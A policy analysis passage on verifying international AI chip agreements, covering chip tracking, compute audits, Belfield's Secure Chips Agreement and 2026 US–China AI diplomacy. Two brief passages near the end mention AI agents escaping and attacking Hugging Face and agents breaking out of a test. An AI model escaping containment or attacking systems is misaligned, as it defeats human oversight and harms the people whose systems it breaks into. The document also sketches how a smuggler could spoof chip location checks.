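The risk of detection can also change what the buyer does. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected but lose 30 in future access if inspectors caught it. Once the chance of detection passes 25%, it does better by not cheating, even if its intentions are as bad as ever.

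All of this assumes that the supplier can act on what it learns. Discovering that someone has copied a model's weights doesn't get them back, so even perfect detection may leave S unchanged for weights.

### Locating chips

The available tools differ a lot in what they can detect and in how soon anyone could use them.

| Tool | What it can detect | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
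| Chip location checks | A chip that has left its declared country | Who rents the chip, and for what | Tracking software exists; versions that resist tampering need work |
| Data-centre security standards | Weak protection against thieves and insiders | Misuse by the operator or the host government | Usable now, except at the highest levels |
| Inspectors who count chips | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites | Usable now, if governments admit them |
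| Hardware that measures or limits use | Training above an agreed limit | Chips without the hardware | Years of development |
| Audits of large training runs | Large amounts of unexplained computing | Work spread over many small sites | Partly usable with full access |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, then measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because busy networks also cause delays. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers this method harder to fool than satellite positioning. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that it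 depends on a secret key inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could have a decoy in Kuala Lumpur answer the challenges and send the chip to Shenzhen.

The US Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that required location verification and made chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every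 year for half a century.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia later announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, though tracking smugglers who try to defeat the software is harder.

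The trackers under the Chip Security Act would mainly help officials enforce a list of forbidden destinations, not replace it. The same defence package is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.

Informants may be as useful as trackers. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblowers and staff interviews highly, because both can expose many kinds of violation and have worked before. It took a defector to reveal the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But an engineer in Beijing who reports a ministry takes a much greater risk than one in Singapore who reports a smuggler.

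### Checking what chips are used for

Someone can train a forbidden model on chips without ever moving them. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates such records as usable today, though they don't cover companies that own their chips or customers who split their work between providers. Software that looks for patterns typical of AI training has identified it with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested the software on users who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

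A meter built into the chip would provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. A more secure proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case to record or block forbidden uses. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

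Until such hardware exists, inspectors could audit a data centre's records. The operator would declare what its chips had been used for, and the inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on machines both sides trusted. They would then check whether the unexplained computing was enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which can do about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Over 90 days, that gives it 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90), and a forbidden run would take about 7.1 million. Inspectors can therefore rule out a forbidden run at that site if they can verify how 14.5 million chip-hours, or about two-thirds, were used. But three such sites could each pass with 2.5 million chip-hours unexplained, which together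 would be enough for a forbidden run. Training a model across several sites is getting easier, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres.

Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a link to the outside world that is only fast enough to send text answers, not to carry the much heavier traffic of a large training run. A supplier could sell such groups to a customer it trusted to run models but not to train them. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology.

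These tools would do little to help a supplier detect repression. A police ministry can use a licensed model to summarise dissidents' messages without running any forbidden training or diverting any chips. To catch this, inspectors would have to monitor every use of the model, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult. Conduct-based rules are therefore much better suited to addressing chip diversion and dangerous training than repression.

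### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make access to chips depend on compliance with common rules. He based it on the part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that stops members from exporting nuclear material to states without international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant, but could reconsider if that state began to comply.

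To comply, a government would have to regulate its own developers. Belfield would start by having developers notify their government before a frontier training run, explain how they protect model weights, report large data centres and share safety test results. Later, regulators could demand a risk assessment before training and block the release of unsafe models. Security standards could draw on five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best state hackers.

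He describes four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and sellers log every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chip until it passes lawfully to the next, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as location checks and limits on how many chips can work together.
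4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that don't take part.

The agreement would be enforceable because chips go out of date quickly. A government that broke the rules would keep its old chips but couldn't buy the next generation, so it would fall behind. At first, only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively, because they control the supply chain.

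Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might look as unequal as the nuclear treaty. In 2024 he thought that diversion was fairly small, but Epoch AI's later median estimate was that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. He also argued that China would benefit because the agreement offered it a way to regain the access to chips that existing controls deny it. That incentive has weakened since Washington began licensing H200 sales without asking Beijing to regulate its developers to an international standard.

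Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and probably without China. If so, its founders would still be sorting states by alliance, at least until outsiders had a real chance to qualify. The United States might also fail the test, since it had no comprehensive federal AI law in June 2026. A rule that exempted the states that wrote it would be hard to describe as conduct-based.

### Verification between rivals

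Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case in which the United States and China have made an agreement and each suspects the other of using the full resources of a state to cheat. They examine how each could check where the other's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model presented for safety tests is the one in use.

The main argument is that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed, and they could start as soon as governments let them in. Remote location checks would be less intrusive but require more secure chips. For safety tests, part of a chip could run only code that both sides had approved, so neither could switch models or steal the other's. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

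A review of verification methods concludes that countries with strong political will could probably verify many agreements even on short notice, although the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research first. Both claims can be true only because early verification would rely mostly on inspectors, and neither the United States nor China has offered to admit any.

Verification wouldn't necessarily replace export controls. Scher and Thiergart point out that controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, which makes verification easier because fewer governments have to cooperate.

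### Where trust is still needed

Even thorough inspectors would have to trust governments about anything left undeclared. Satellites can pick up the heat of a large data centre, so a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but many small sites would be easier to conceal. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory.

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't help with those already sold or smuggled. If China's government kept 100,000 H100s out of a new registry, those chips could carry out about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 30 times the limit in the earlier example. An agreement would therefore need an honest declaration of existing stocks, or enough intelligence to expose a dishonest one.

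Theft of model weights is even harder to detect, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees that a state would have to tamper with many devices to train forbidden models, but one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. They suggest testing a random one in a thousand finished devices. If someone has tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000). If someone has tampered with only one, the chance is 0.1%.

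Governments would also have to trust the equipment. Beijing has already summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, so it is unlikely to welcome an American tracker in its data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs design the security processor jointly, or that each build its own and the device lock itself if the two processors disagree. Either approach would let a state rely on the hardware without trusting the other side's engineers, but the rivals would first have to agree on a design.

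### US–China dealings in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

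On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

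These are announced aims, and so far they include hardly any duties that either side could verify.

| Announcement | Stated commitment | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | To set one up | Whether anyone answers, but not whether an incident went unreported |
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Whether meetings take place |
| Testing methods | An expectation of exchanging them | Only the documents it receives |
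| Human control of military AI | Human involvement in major military actions | Nothing yet |

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the September announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. They also haven't said what counts as a major action.

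The main evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the White House had not published its own summary of the Shenzhen meeting by 20 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer than what Bessent described. A narrower agreement in November 2024 was better documented. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the American and Chinese summaries both recorded that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

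Verifying human control would be very hard. An inspector might see an officer approve every drone strike during a visit, but a software update could remove the approval step a week later. Still, both governments have their own reasons to keep command of their weapons, so the understanding may hold without inspection.

The incident channel could also work with little trust. If escaped American AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington, and a record of accurate warnings would make the explanation more credible.

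The talks continued despite the new chip controls, which is evidence against the view that restrictions make cooperation impossible. The evidence is weak because neither side had to give up much, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. The talks also don't show that restrictions persuade China to negotiate, since Beijing has not accepted any limit on its developers in return for chips.

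### When good conduct ends

Verification can show that a state has behaved well so far, but a supplier also needs to know what the state will do with a capability the supplier can't take back. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. A government could similarly follow every rule on AI chips until it had enough of them, then close its data centres to inspectors. Judging the government's character or institutions might give a supplier some warning that its record of compliance would not.

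This is a serious problem for model weights and a smaller one for hosted access, which a supplier can end within days. Chips fall in between. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 chips a year, and each chip loses half its competitive value every year. After many years, the buyer's stock is worth about 20,000 new chips. If the supplier then stops deliveries, the stock is worth 10,000 a year later and 5,000 the year after. Selling in yearly batches therefore gives the supplier continuing influence over a buyer who wants to stay near the frontier.

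Control over future chip supplies gives much less influence over a buyer who doesn't need newer chips, because an ageing chip still runs existing surveillance software as well as it did when new. A buyer's good conduct with small early batches also proves little, since Kydd's model implies that a hostile government will behave well to get larger ones.

Access to chips would be easier to withdraw if they needed regular permission to keep working. Belfield describes a processor that slows down or stops without a fresh digital certificate from another party. After the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, few governments would want to build a hospital system on chips that Washington could switch off. Belfield also lists control by several parties as a possible feature, which could prevent one government from acting alone but might also slow it down.

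### A lead first, or limits now

Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months before relying on agreements with China. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong chip controls and very strong security for model weights could make international cooperation unnecessary, at least in the short term, because the United States could then control frontier development through its own laws. But a lead in chips is worth much less if China can steal the models, and American developers' security has fallen far short of what this approach would require.

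*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours preparing mutual limits now. It proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above an agreed amount of compute. Chips would have built-in caps and need licences to run, and registries would track who held them. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The paper doesn't assume that the hardware or the political will exists yet. It also accepts that more efficient methods would make any fixed limit obsolete, so experts would have to keep revising it.

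Anthropic's argument leaves out that waiting could make an agreement harder to verify. Suppliers can require trackers and meters in new chips only while a few friendly countries make nearly all of them. Ansari warns that this period may last no longer than it takes to develop and spread the hardware. If the United States uses that time to build a lead while China learns to mass-produce its own chips, Washington might have more bargaining power but fewer ways to verify an agreement. Starting research on verification hardware now would reduce this problem without requiring either government to accept a limit yet.

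Amodei moved partway towards mutual limits in September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian news agency ANI summarises the essay's three steps as outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

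Embedded evaluators could notice problems that chip trackers can't detect, such as agents breaking out of a test. They would check American companies first, so the proposal is less one-sided than a rule aimed only at foreign states. But an evaluator chosen by Anthropic would give Beijing little assurance, and a Chinese developer that paced itself would want to know that its American rivals were doing the same. The second and third steps would need some of the verification that neither country has yet accepted. Two weeks after the essay appeared, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November he was open to "reasonable" regulation, provided it didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value.
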